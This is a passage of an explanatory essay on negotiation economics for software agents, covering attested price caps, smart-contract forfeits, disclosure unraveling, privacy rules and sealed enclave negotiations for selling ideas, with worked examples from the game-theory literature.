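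Even if nobody could stop the program, the owner could telephone the seller and buy the machine himself. He could also send a second agent with a new key and a new mandate, or come back tomorrow. The seller would welcome any of these, because it also gains from a deal above the cap. To make the cap believable, the workshop would have to prove that it has no other way to make a deal, which is as hard as proving that it has no other bank account.

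A deadline can close some of these routes. Suppose the seller must clear its factory by Friday evening, only the enclave's key can draw on the workshop's account, and the bank needs until Monday to accept a different key. The cap then holds until after the deadline. The bank's delay makes the commitment binding, and the attestation report shows the seller what the program with the key will do. The seller would still need the bank's signature to confirm the delay, and to believe that the workshop couldn't borrow the money elsewhere.

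A cap that holds can also prevent the workshop from getting the machine. If the seller's true minimum were $70,000, the cap would rule out any deal, whereas without it the two would settle at $85,000 and the workshop would gain $15,000. A workshop that can't tell whether the minimum is $60,000 or $70,000 gains from the cap only if the lower figure is more likely. The seller might also refuse a $5,000 gain out of anger. Even if the minimum is certainly $60,000, the workshop benefits from the cap only if the seller gives in more than 57% of the time.

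### When both sides can commit

The seller can use the same tactic and bind itself to refuse anything below $95,000. The table shows what each side gains.

| | Seller stays flexible | Seller refuses less than $95,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop stays flexible | $20,000 each | Workshop $5,000, seller $35,000 |
| Workshop refuses more than $65,000 | Workshop $35,000, seller $5,000 | No deal |

The workshop does better to commit if the seller is flexible, but if the seller has committed, the workshop does better to stay flexible and gain $5,000 than to commit and gain nothing. The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which exactly one side commits, and each side prefers the one in which it commits.

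It also has a symmetric outcome in which each side commits at random without seeing the other's choice. If *p* is the chance that the other side commits, committing earns $35,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible earns $5,000 × *p* + $20,000 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.75, so neither side has a reason to change if each commits three times in four. Both commit in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of negotiations, and all of those fail. Each side gains $8,750 on average, less than half of what it would get if neither could commit.

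More modest commitments do less damage. With a cap of $75,000 and a floor of $85,000, each side has a 25% chance of committing, by the same calculation. About 6% of negotiations fail, and each side's expected gain is $18,750.

In experiments, people who could commit to a minimum have made fairly modest demands. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students divided €12 in pairs. A proposer suggested a split, and a responder set the least they would accept. Without a deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some versions, the responder could announce an irrevocable minimum beforehand. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, since a selfish proposer would settle for €2, but responders committed to about €6.40 on average. They earned about €1.24 more per round than responders in the version without commitments, though no more than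 the proposers they faced.

When both players could commit at the same time, almost all players had settled on €5 or €6 by the last rounds. They failed to agree less often than players who couldn't commit, and their failure rate was far below 56%. But both players can see the halfway point of €12, whereas the workshop and the seller don't know each other's reservation prices. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute the restraint to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity, and an agent trained only for profit may have neither.

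People do not always make their commitments as strong as they could. In an experiment reported in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose how much they would lose by backing down. Fewer than 40% chose a loss large enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

### When a commitment may not hold

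An enclave that made commitments more reliable could leave both sides worse off. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* describes a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen in which each side can try to commit before the talks, but the attempt may fail. In this model, both sides may be unable to avoid making aggressive, incompatible demands.

In the milling machine sale, suppose each side tries to commit to taking almost the whole $40,000, and each attempt holds with probability *q*. If the other side's attempt holds, a party that stays flexible gets almost nothing, so it loses little by trying to commit too. If the other side's attempt fails, a party whose own attempt holds gets nearly $40,000 instead of $20,000. Both sides therefore try, and the talks fail whenever both attempts hold, which happens with probability *q*². If *q* is 50%, a quarter of negotiations fail and each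 side expects about $15,000. If *q* is 90%, 81% fail and each expects about $3,800. The model also has outcomes in which one side commits, the other gives way and the sale goes through, but only when commitments are completely certain.

An earlier model, in Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), assumes that each side privately knows what it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), talks in this model can end in impasse, and if high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of impasse. A small risk that the other side would find it too costly to back down does not deter either side from making a tough demand, so both make one, and occasionally neither backs down.

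Attestation doesn't remove Crawford's problem, because the attestation report identifies the program but doesn't show what the owner would lose by bypassing it. A deposit that the owner would publicly forfeit would reveal at least part of that loss. Dutta studies a case closer to the deposit, in which both sides learn the size of such losses once their demands clash.

A commitment that a party can revoke is still useful if both sides know the costs of revoking it from the start. *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) describes two sides that each claim a share of the surplus and can later back down at a cost. A side's share rises with what it would lose for each further dollar it concedes. If the workshop would lose *k* dollars per dollar conceded and the seller *m*, the workshop gets (1 + *k*)/(2 + *k* + *m*) of the surplus. When *k* and *m* are both 1, the two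 sides split it evenly. If the workshop raises *k* to 3, it gets two thirds of the $40,000, and the price falls to about $73,300. Neither side pays the penalty, because both foresee the result and make compatible claims.

The workshop could prove its penalty rate by attesting to a program that controls its deposit. But the seller could then raise its own rate to 3, which would bring the price back to $80,000.

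Very weak commitments affect the price less. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies commitments that quite likely leave each side free to compromise later. As the power to commit shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches a version of Nash's solution that may give one side more weight than the other.

A lender that has to approve the purchase would be another party that could commit. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone must agree, an inefficient outcome is always possible. An efficient outcome is possible only if there are few enough parties and their commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority voting, every outcome in the model is efficient.

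### When the other side may not see it

Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that a commitment becomes worthless if the other side sees it even slightly imperfectly. In his model, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move through a signal that is occasionally wrong. If the seller is sure that the workshop has not installed a cap, it will treat any report of a cap as an error and keep asking for $80,000. A cap would then gain the workshop nothing, so the workshop doesn't install one, and the seller's belief is correct.

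van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader's move is not entirely predictable, the follower has a reason to pay attention to the signal. They showed that when the signal is nearly perfect, there is always an equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage.

The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) supported them. Leaders earned 4.80 if they committed and the follower gave way, and 3.20 in the ordinary outcome. When 1% of the signals were wrong, 13 of 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When 10% were wrong, the number who committed rose from 7 to 14 over the same rounds.

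Attestation leaves little doubt about which program the enclave has loaded. But the seller needs to know whether that program's decision on the purchase is final, and attestation leaves much more doubt about that.

The cost of checking a commitment can also matter. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, many standard games end as if the follower could not observe it. A seller that already expects a cap has no reason to pay to check for one, and a workshop that foresees this has no reason to install one. The seller's computer can verify a signature in milliseconds, but somebody has to read the source code to find out whether the program enforces a cap. The workshop should therefore keep the program short, or have an auditor whom the seller already trusts vouch for it. However, *Sequential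 Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that in contests where the follower can pay for a more or less precise view of the leader's move, one equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

The other side can seldom see what a principal has told its agent. Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that a secret contract with an agent cannot act as a commitment if everyone knows both that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating the agent. When these conditions fail, terms that the principal included for other reasons can bind the agent. For example, a human buyer whose bonus depends on staying under budget may really prefer to walk away.

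A software agent has no bonus to lose, so a buyer's secret instruction to refuse a price of $80,000 gives the seller little reason to lower it. Attestation lets the seller check the instruction. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which using a delegate helped whichever player did so when the other side could see the delegate's incentives. But the seller still can't see a buyer's private plan to replace the agent if its refusal fails.

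*Unobservable contracts as precommitments* studies games with several moves in which both players can sign secret contracts, and finds that delegation can then support outcomes better for both players than the usual prediction.

### Forfeits that a program enforces

A forfeit can apply however the workshop buys the machine, so it deals with the second agent and the telephone call better than a cap does. The workshop could set one up with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by published rules. If the contract's author leaves no way to change the rules, nobody can cancel them later. The workshop might lock up $36,000 until Saturday under a rule that destroys the money if anyone proves the workshop paid this seller more than $65,000.

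The deposit has to exceed $35,000, the workshop's gain at a price of $65,000. With a deposit of only $10,000, the workshop would still gain by buying at any price below $90,000. The seller could hold out for $75,000, which would leave the workshop with a gain of $15,000 after it forfeited the deposit.

A contract that destroys the deposit improves on the bet in Schelling's example because it leaves nobody for the seller to bargain with. The third party in the bet collects nothing if the buyer keeps his word, so the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation would be too expensive.

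But enforcing the contract requires knowing the price, and neither side wants to report a sale at $80,000. They could write $65,000 on the invoice and add $15,000 for "training", or the owner's brother could buy the machine and lease it to the workshop. The contract could make this riskier by offering a reward to anyone who exposes such a deal, though a small firm may have no employee who knows enough to claim it.

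The workshop could instead use an enclave-controlled wallet, like the one Austgen and colleagues built, with a rule that forbids paying this seller more than $65,000. But the rule would cover only the money in that wallet, so the workshop could pay anything above $65,000 from other funds.

Smart contracts can also start a race to commit. In a Stackelberg attack, one party publishes a contract that binds it before the others can respond, so they have to adapt to it. The attack is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which one of two firms fixes its output first. The contract can also depend on what the other side publishes. For example, the workshop's contract could cap the price at $65,000 and forbid any purchase if the seller later publishes a contract of its own. A seller that read this in time would know that publishing a $95,000 floor would lose it the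 $5,000 gain from a sale.

A blockchain can solve the problem of crossing letters because it records the order in which contracts are published. Each side can write its contract so that it lapses if the other's was published earlier. The two commitments then never clash, and the first side to publish gains $35,000 while the other gains $5,000. But because publishing first is worth an extra $30,000, each side has a reason to spend heavily on speed or to commit before it knows enough about the machine.

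### How the seller can answer

The seller can bind itself first, and it doesn't have to demand $95,000. If it already has an enforceable floor of $80,000, a workshop that caps its offer at $65,000 would only lose the $20,000 it would have gained by buying at the floor. A dealer with many customers can commit to a floor without trusted hardware by saying that it would have to give everyone else the same discount. As Schelling observed, the party with more negotiations elsewhere has more reputation to lose by giving way. A workshop that buys one machine every ten years can't easily use its reputation this way.

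The seller could also refuse to look at reports of the workshop's cap. Schelling noted that a party known to be out of reach of messages is harder to threaten. If the workshop knows beforehand that the seller's agent discards every such report, it has little reason to install a cap. The seller can prove this policy by attesting to its agent's program. That program must also hold its price when the workshop keeps refusing offers, or the cap would work without any report. Refusing to look is therefore another way for the seller to commit to a price, and the seller must do it before the workshop installs its cap, because ignoring a cap doesn't remove it.

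A conditional commitment leaves more room to bargain. The seller's agent could promise to split the surplus evenly with a flexible buyer and to sell nothing to one that has bound itself to a price below $80,000. The workshop would then gain $20,000 by staying flexible and nothing by committing. But refusing a committed buyer costs the seller the $5,000 it could have made, so its promise has to be as hard to undo as the buyer's price cap. The seller also has to know which kind of buyer it faces, and although the workshop can show a commitment it has made, it can't prove that it has made none.

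Finally, the two sides could agree on a cooling-off rule before the talks, under which an agent's refusal to go above or below a price expires after a day. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model commitments that lapse at random. In their model, both sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms.

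A stronger rule would cancel both commitments whenever they clash and let the two sides bargain again. If the delay from bargaining again cost each side $500, a clash would give each $19,500 instead of nothing. Committing would then be better for each side whatever the other did. Both would commit, the rule would cancel both commitments, and they would settle at $80,000. Each would get more than twice the $8,750 it could expect without the rule. But both have to accept the rule before either commits, and a workshop that expects to commit first and gain $35,000 by doing so would refuse.

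## If claims can be checked cheaply, must everyone reveal?

A negotiator can usually choose whether to commit itself to a price, but it may have less choice about whether to prove a fact. If most sellers can show a signed outside offer and this one shows none, the workshop will wonder why. Under some conditions, that suspicion forces negotiators to reveal unfavourable facts as well as favourable ones, a process economists call unraveling.

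### Five sellers

In a simple example, five sellers of identical milling machines each bargain with a buyer who values the machine at $100,000. Each seller's only alternative is an outside offer, which is $50,000 for one seller, $60,000 for the next, and so on up to $90,000. The price is halfway between $100,000 and what the buyer believes the outside offer is. Each seller can prove its exact offer for free or stay silent. The buyers know the five possible offers but not which seller they face.

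If every seller stayed silent, a buyer would assume the average offer, $70,000, and pay $85,000. The seller with the $80,000 offer could get $90,000 by proving it, and the seller with the $90,000 offer could get $95,000, so both do. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most $70,000, so they assume a lower average, which gives another seller a reason to prove its offer.

| Offers of the silent sellers | Average | Price for a silent seller | Who does better by proving its offer |
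|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to $90,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 | The sellers with $80,000 and $90,000 |
| $50,000 to $70,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | The seller with $70,000 |
| $50,000 and $60,000 | $55,000 | $77,500 | The seller with $60,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | Nobody |

Only the seller with the worst offer stays silent, and by then every buyer can work out what it has.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) retells an earlier version about crates of oranges. The buyer can't open a crate before delivery but can count the oranges afterwards, and sellers face stiff penalties for lying. The seller with 100 oranges says so, then the seller with 99, and so on down to one. Unraveling can therefore happen without immediate proof, and a signed statement that a court can check later may be enough.

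Range proofs do not remove the pressure to reveal either. The seller with the $80,000 offer could prove only that the offer is at least $70,000, but a sceptical buyer would then assume it is exactly $70,000. To get full value from its offer, the seller has to set the threshold at $80,000.

### When a listener can assume the worst

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, ask when the same thing happens in other situations, including voting, competition between firms and expert advice. Their answer relies on sceptical beliefs. If an expert is vague about some point, the decision-maker makes an assumption about it that leads to a decision the expert will dislike, which gives the expert a reason to be precise. The paper calls the assumed situation the "worst case type".

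The parties also need suitable evidence, which *Evidence Reading Mechanisms* (Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2019) calls an evidence base. Each situation must have a message that nobody in a different situation would be both willing and able to send. For a seller with an $80,000 offer, "at least $80,000" is such a message. Sellers with lower offers can't prove it, and sellers with higher offers don't want buyers to think they have only $80,000.

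Sometimes the buyer has no single worst case to assume about a silent seller. Suppose a seller in a hurry wants to pass as patient to get a better price, while a patient seller wants to pass as hurried so that the buyer will make time for it. Whether the buyer reads silence as patience or as hurry, the seller of the other type will stay silent.

### Where unraveling stops

A proof that takes milliseconds to compute may still require the seller to pay an engineer, or may annoy the rival whose offer it shows. Robert Verrecchia analysed costly disclosure in 1983. If each proof in the example costs $4,000, the sellers with offers of $70,000 or more still pay for one. The seller with the $60,000 offer doesn't, because proving it would raise the price by only $2,500. Peppet cites a study of used-car auctions on eBay that fits this pattern. Sellers readily posted photographs, which cost little and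 could be checked by the buyer on collection, but disclosed less as disclosure became more expensive.

Unraveling also stops early if some sellers have no evidence to show, a case Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose outside offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $50,000 and $90,000, but half of all sellers can't prove theirs because the rival bidder made it by telephone. Let 0 stand for $50,000 and 1 for $90,000. Sellers with evidence show it if their offer is above some point *x* and otherwise stay silent.

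Out of 100 sellers, 50 are silent because they have no proof, and their offers average 0.5. Another 50*x* are silent by choice, and their offers average *x*/2. The average among all silent sellers is therefore (25 + 25*x*²)/(50 + 50*x*), or (1 + *x*²)/(2 + 2*x*). A seller at *x* does equally well by revealing or staying silent, so this average must equal *x*. That gives *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, and *x* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

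In dollars, the dividing line is about $66,600. A seller with a provable offer of $60,000 can withhold the proof and pass for a seller that has none, and the buyer then treats its offer as $66,600. But the buyer treats an honest seller the same way if it has an $88,000 offer made by telephone that it can't prove. The buyer proposes $83,300, so that seller goes to the rival instead.

The range in which a seller with evidence gains by withholding it shrinks as proof becomes more common. If a share *q* of sellers has no evidence, the dividing line is √*q*/(1 + √*q*). It falls to about $59,600 when one seller in ten lacks evidence. When one in a hundred does, it falls to $53,600, and a buyer would offer a silent seller only $76,800. This most hurts honest latecomers whose banks or customers don't yet issue signed documents.

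Shishkin (2023) considers someone who first decides whether to seek evidence and can later hide a bad result by claiming to have none. Before testing her project, an entrepreneur may want investors to see detailed results whatever they are, because a moderately poor result would still give her some chance of funding. Once she has a poor result, she may prefer to hide it. The seller of the milling machine could avoid this problem by having an enclave test the spindle and publish the result either way. But the buyer would have to know that the seller hadn't already run a private test.

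### People who don't suspect silence

The argument also assumes that listeners draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number from one to five and either showed it or stayed silent. The other player guessed the number and earned more when the guess was accurate, while the first player earned more when the guess was high.

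Players showed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the other player, who had to guess the number, to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. A column about the experiment, published on the economics site VoxEU, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

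A buyer who trusts silent sellers too much can overpay. If the buyer in the five-seller example always assumed that a silent seller had a $70,000 offer, only the sellers with offers of $80,000 and $90,000 would gain by proving them. The other three have offers averaging $60,000, so the buyer would overpay them by $5,000 on average. Silence can benefit a seller even if only some buyers are this trusting. The seller with the $60,000 offer gets $80,000 by proving it. If it stays silent, it gets $85,000 from a trusting buyer and $75,000 from a fully sceptical one, so it earns more on average by staying silent whenever more than half of buyers are trusting.

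Shoppers had a similar problem with salad dressings before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. Peppet describes a study by Alan Mathios, which found that low-fat dressings consistently carried labels and fattier ones did not. Mathios suggested that shoppers couldn't tell how bad an unlabelled dressing might be, because fat content has no obvious upper limit. Buyers of a machine with an undisclosed repair history have the same difficulty, although they know it is worth at least its scrap value.

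An AI agent that negotiates thousands of times could get the feedback that the guessers needed, but a workshop that buys one machine every ten years cannot, unless its software supplier learns from many customers' deals. The experiment tested people, so it does not show how much a language model would infer from silence.

### Which side has to reveal?

The five sellers all want to seem to have good alternatives, and a signed offer can support that claim. A buyer that wants to seem poor or indifferent has no such proof, because it could always have another account or order that the seller has not seen. The seller therefore learns nothing when a buyer fails to prove that it is poor. Unraveling can expose the sellers' alternatives while the buyer's reservation price stays private.

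This asymmetry depends on the claim as well as on who makes it.

| What the party wants to show | Can it prove this? | What a sceptic infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| The seller has a high outside offer | Yes, with a signed offer | It has a low offer or none |
| The buyer can get the machine cheaply elsewhere | Yes, with a dealer's signed quote | It has no cheap alternative |
| The buyer can afford the asking price | Yes, with a bank credential | It may be unable to pay |
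| The buyer has little money | No | Nothing |
| The machine is worth little to the buyer | No | Nothing |

A buyer may have to prove it has $100,000 to get a seller's attention, then later wish it could claim to have little money. Sham offers weaken the pressure on sellers to reveal signed offers from other buyers, because a buyer that distrusts such offers won't pay much more to a seller that has one.

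### Proving your value to a seller that sets the price

If the seller names a final price, a buyer that proves exactly what the machine is worth to it gains nothing from the trade, because the seller can charge that full amount. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) shows that a buyer can still gain by proving only that its value lies within a range.

In their main example, scaled up here to the milling machine, the buyer values the good at anything from $0 to $100,000, with every figure equally likely. Selling costs the seller nothing more. Without any proof of the buyer's value, the seller earns the most on average by charging $50,000, which the buyer accepts half the time.

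Now suppose a buyer can either prove its exact value or stay silent. A buyer who proves a value of $70,000 pays $70,000. So if the price for silent buyers is $50,000, everyone who values the machine above that stays silent. Ali and colleagues prove that the price for silent buyers never falls below $50,000, so no buyer does better than it would without proof. Buyers can also do worse, because in one possible outcome the seller assumes that any silent buyer values the machine at $100,000, so all buyers reveal their values and the seller takes the whole surplus.

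With partial evidence, buyers can prove which bracket they fall in: $50,000 to $100,000, $25,000 to $50,000, $12,500 to $25,000, and so on. The seller then charges the bottom of the bracket. If it charged $30,000 instead of $25,000 in the second bracket, it would lose one sale in five, and its average revenue per buyer would fall to $24,000.

| What buyers prove | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
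|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| Their exact values | The buyer's value | $0 | $50,000 |
| Their bracket | The bottom of the bracket | $16,700 | $33,300 |

Brackets help the seller too, because everyone now buys. They don't unravel, because a buyer at the bottom of a bracket would pay the same price if it revealed its exact value.

The workshop would have trouble using this method, because a buyer in the second bracket has to prove that it values the machine at no more than $50,000. Facts related to that value may be easier to certify. Ali and colleagues mention that an intermediary could confirm a person's income, age or address within a range. Similarly, a social security office could certify that a firm employs fewer than ten people, which a seller might take as a sign that the firm values the machine less.

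Everyone also has to use the same brackets. In this equilibrium, a seller that saw an unusual range such as "$30,000 to $45,000" would assume the buyer's value was at the top of it and charge $45,000. Everyone revealing everything also remains a possible outcome, so Ali and colleagues say that buyers need some coordination. A wallet supplier could coordinate them by offering only the standard brackets.

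### When two sellers compete

When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing evidence can help the buyer. Ali and colleagues model two firms at opposite ends of a line, with a buyer somewhere between them. Suppose two dealers are 200 miles apart, haulage costs $100 a mile, and neither dealer knows where the buyer is. Each dealer adds $20,000 to its cost. If the buyer is a workshop 30 miles from the eastern dealer, it pays that markup plus $3,000 for haulage, a total of $23,000 above the dealer's cost.

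The workshop can do better by proving its address to the western dealer only. That dealer learns that the workshop is far away and cuts its markup to zero to win the sale, though buying there would still cost the workshop $17,000 in haulage. The eastern dealer infers from the workshop's silence that the workshop is within 50 miles, but not exactly where, so its best markup is $10,000. The workshop buys from the eastern dealer for $13,000 above cost and saves $10,000.

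Buyers near the middle do best by proving their address to both dealers, which then compete hard for the sale. A plain government credential is enough for this, because an issuer can certify an address exactly. But the workshop must be able to show the credential to one dealer without the other seeing it. If the western dealer passed it on, the eastern dealer could raise its markup to almost $14,000.

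### Does more proof leave people better off?

In the five-seller example, if nobody could prove anything, buyers would offer every seller $85,000. The seller with a $90,000 offer elsewhere would take that instead, although its machine is worth $100,000 to the buyer. Free proof makes that one sale possible, which adds $10,000 of surplus.

Proof doesn't benefit the sellers as a group. Without it they receive $430,000, from four sales at $85,000 and one at the rival's $90,000. With free proof they receive $425,000, and the buyers gain $15,000. If each proof costs $4,000, three sellers spend $12,000 to save a deal worth $10,000, and the sellers as a group are left with $413,000. They would be better off if nobody could prove an offer, but each of the three still does better by proving its own.

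Carroll (2019), in *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, accounts for such costs by judging trading rules on the benefit left after the parties have paid for disclosure, signalling and similar efforts. Schmitz, in *Contracting under Adverse Selection*, finds another possible problem, which is that the total surplus can be smaller when a buyer's private information is certifiable, even though the buyer then has fewer ways to misrepresent it.

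Peppet is concerned about privacy. He imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified bank, medical, employment and court records that people could share with a click. Digital wallets may become something close to this. He describes a car insurer that offered discounts of up to 25% to people who let it monitor their driving. At first only careful drivers benefit, but eventually the insurer may assume that anyone who refuses a monitor drives badly. Giving people control over their data doesn't prevent this, because others can pressure them to disclose it.

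One of Peppet's students found that a classmate was telling employers in interviews that she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt she now had to say something similar, true or not. People who defend disclosure reply that careful drivers shouldn't have to subsidise bad ones. Peppet acknowledges this argument, and says it is hard to say exactly what harm the pressure to disclose causes.

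The law review article *Privacy and Markets* argues that markets need secrecy. A buyer who doesn't know a seller's politics can concentrate on quality and price. It also argues that business partners, who are always tempted by better deals elsewhere, build trust partly by choosing what to tell each other.

The case for proof is strongest when a fact decides whether a deal should happen, such as whether the buyer can pay or the spindle works. It is weaker when the fact mainly affects the price, as a proven outside offer often does. The privacy objection matters less for a machine-tool firm than for a tenant or job applicant whose agent holds medical and criminal records.

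### Can rules protect silence?

One of the three kinds of rule Peppet compares is the "don't ask" rule, which forbids asking for certain information. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking job applicants about disabilities. Such rules seldom stop unraveling, because people with favourable facts volunteer them. If a trading platform barred sellers from asking for proof of funds, rich buyers could still offer it.

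A "don't tell" rule forbids disclosure. US banks, for example, may not publicise their examination results, because if healthy banks did so, customers might flee weaker banks that could have survived with help. Peppet doubts that such rules could work widely for individuals, who have a right to talk about themselves. People can also find substitutes for a banned statement. Some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' finances but may favour early applicants who make a binding commitment to attend if admitted, and these applicants tend to need less aid.

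Peppet thinks "don't use" rules are the most promising. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information even if a customer offers it. Many people doubt that regulators can fully enforce it. Attestation could help a little by letting an insurer show that its pricing program never receives genetic data. But it would not show whether an employee had seen the data and adjusted the price by hand.

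Peppet also mentions a proposal to make disclosure impossible. James Miller and Lixin Gao suggested that presidents keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open during their lifetimes. The public could then draw no conclusion from a president's failure to release a diary. An enclave could likewise hold a seller's outside offers and have no function for proving them. But the seller could ask the rival for a second signed copy, so the workshop might still wonder why the seller hadn't done so. As a compromise, an enclave that runs both agents could disclose facts only if the two sides reach a deal.

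Social norms can protect people who withhold information, without any technology. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. The highest scorers disclosed their scores, but Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold theirs, even when the scores were reasonably good. The researchers suggested that these groups may share a norm against a test they regard as unfair. When people with good scores also withhold them, admissions officers have less reason to assume that a withheld score is low.

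Software defaults could have a similar effect. If half of all sellers used an agent that never proves outside offers, a seller with a $60,000 offer could hide among them, just as it hid among the sellers with telephone offers. This works only if sellers choose their agent before they know what offers they will receive, or don't change it afterwards. Otherwise, sellers with good offers will switch to an agent that can prove them.

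## What changes when both agents negotiate inside one enclave?

A party that reveals a fact to get a better price cannot take it back if the talks fail. When the negotiators are software agents, an enclave can run both of them and then delete what they learned. In such a sealed negotiation, the agents can show each other anything, and only the agreed outcome leaves the enclave. This could help the buyer and seller of a milling machine a little, but it may determine whether someone can sell an idea at all.

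### Selling an idea without giving it away

Suppose an engineer has found a way to make milling cutters last longer. A toolmaker won't pay for the method until it knows what the method is, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the disclosure paradox and trace it to Kenneth Arrow and Richard Nelson. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the clockmaker John Harrison, whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Once he had shown officials the invention, they kept changing the conditions for his reward, and it took him forty years and the help of George III to collect it.

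Their model quantifies the paradox. An idea is worth *ω* if the buyer invests in it, but only *αω* if the inventor develops it alone. Suppose *ω* is $10 million and *α* is 0.4. Without an enclave, the buyer can use whatever the inventor discloses and not pay for it, so the inventor discloses nothing and makes $4 million alone. The buyer gets nothing, and the $6 million that the buyer's investment would have added is lost.

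The engineer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show only that the cutters last twice as long. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the buyer may not know what else to ask. In their example, a buyer gets proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, assumes it is a forklift, and receives an elephant. Second, the proof may itself reveal something valuable. During the Second World War, just learning that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

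A sealed negotiation lets the buyer's agent see the whole idea:

1. The inventor and the buyer each decide whether to send an agent. If either refuses, the inventor keeps the idea secret.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
3. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which judges its value. The two then bargain over the price.
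4. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together.
5. If either agent leaves, or the agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

The agents split the gain from trade evenly, as in Nash's solution. The inventor gets the $4 million it could have made alone plus half of the remaining $6 million, so the price is $7 million and the buyer gains $3 million. In general, the price is *θω*, where *θ* = (1 + *α*)/2.

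Stephenson and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium if the agents do exactly what their principals want and the hardware is secure enough to protect a secret of this value. The inventor discloses everything because hiding a part worth $1 million would lower the price by $700,000, and the hidden part is worth only $400,000 to the inventor.

The proof also assumes that the buyer's agent can tell what the idea is worth by examining it. That may be realistic for software the agent can run, but a new cutter may need months of tests in a workshop.

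### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that misjudges the price. Suppose ideas are worth up to $10 million, and the agent's offer is wrong by a random amount between −*E* and +*E*. The inventor's agent rejects any offer below the correct price. A budget cap stops the buyer's agent from paying more than the correct price of the most valuable idea. The table shows how large *E* can get before the buyer would do better not to take part. The second row is their main example, and most of the other figures follow from their formulas.

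| Share of the value the inventor could get alone (*α*) | Inventor's share in a sale (*θ*) | Largest *E* without a cap | Largest *E* with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 55% | $4.5 million | $10.9 million |
| 20% | 60% | $4 million | $6 million |
| 40% | 70% | $3 million | $3.6 million |

The cap helps a lot when the inventor has a poor alternative, but much less when the inventor could do fairly well alone.

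Stephenson and colleagues claim that budget caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the gains from trade. Their own model doesn't support this, because half of all offers are too low and the inventor's agent rejects them all. It would turn down $6.9 million for the $10 million idea, although the inventor could make only $4 million alone. They consider having the buyer's agent add a little to every offer, but find that this is worthwhile only if *θ* is below one half, and in their model it is always above one half. An inventor's agent that accepted slightly low offers would let many more deals go through, but the buyer could then tell its agent to offer less on purpose.

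### A budget cap as a bargaining tactic

The buyer could also set the budget low to force down the price. If its agent has only $5 million, the inventor of the $10 million idea would rather take that than make $4 million alone, so the buyer would gain $5 million instead of $3 million. This is the same kind of commitment as a refusal to pay more than $65,000 for the milling machine, and it has a similar drawback, because the buyer loses every idea whose inventor could make more than $5 million alone, which here means those worth more than $12.5 million.

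An appendix to the paper suggests that if the idea is divisible, the inventor's agent can respond to the cap by selling less of it, an option the seller of a machine doesn't have. For $5 million, the agent could hand over a part worth about $7.1 million, which keeps the inventor's share at 70%. The buyer would then gain about $2.1 million, less than without the cap. The two sides could also agree to inspect the budget before the talks start.

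### What still gets out

Sealing mainly prevents information from leaking after a failed deal, including what a negotiator reveals through its behaviour. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an agent's pattern of offers can reveal its budget even if cryptography protects the figure itself, and proposes adding randomness to the agent's behaviour. In a sealed negotiation, the principals never see the offers.

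A successful deal can reveal more than a failed one. If the enclave splits the surplus on the milling machine evenly and announces a price of $80,000, the workshop, whose own limit was $100,000, can work out that the seller would have accepted $60,000, because the price is halfway between their limits. Agents that bargain less predictably would reveal less.

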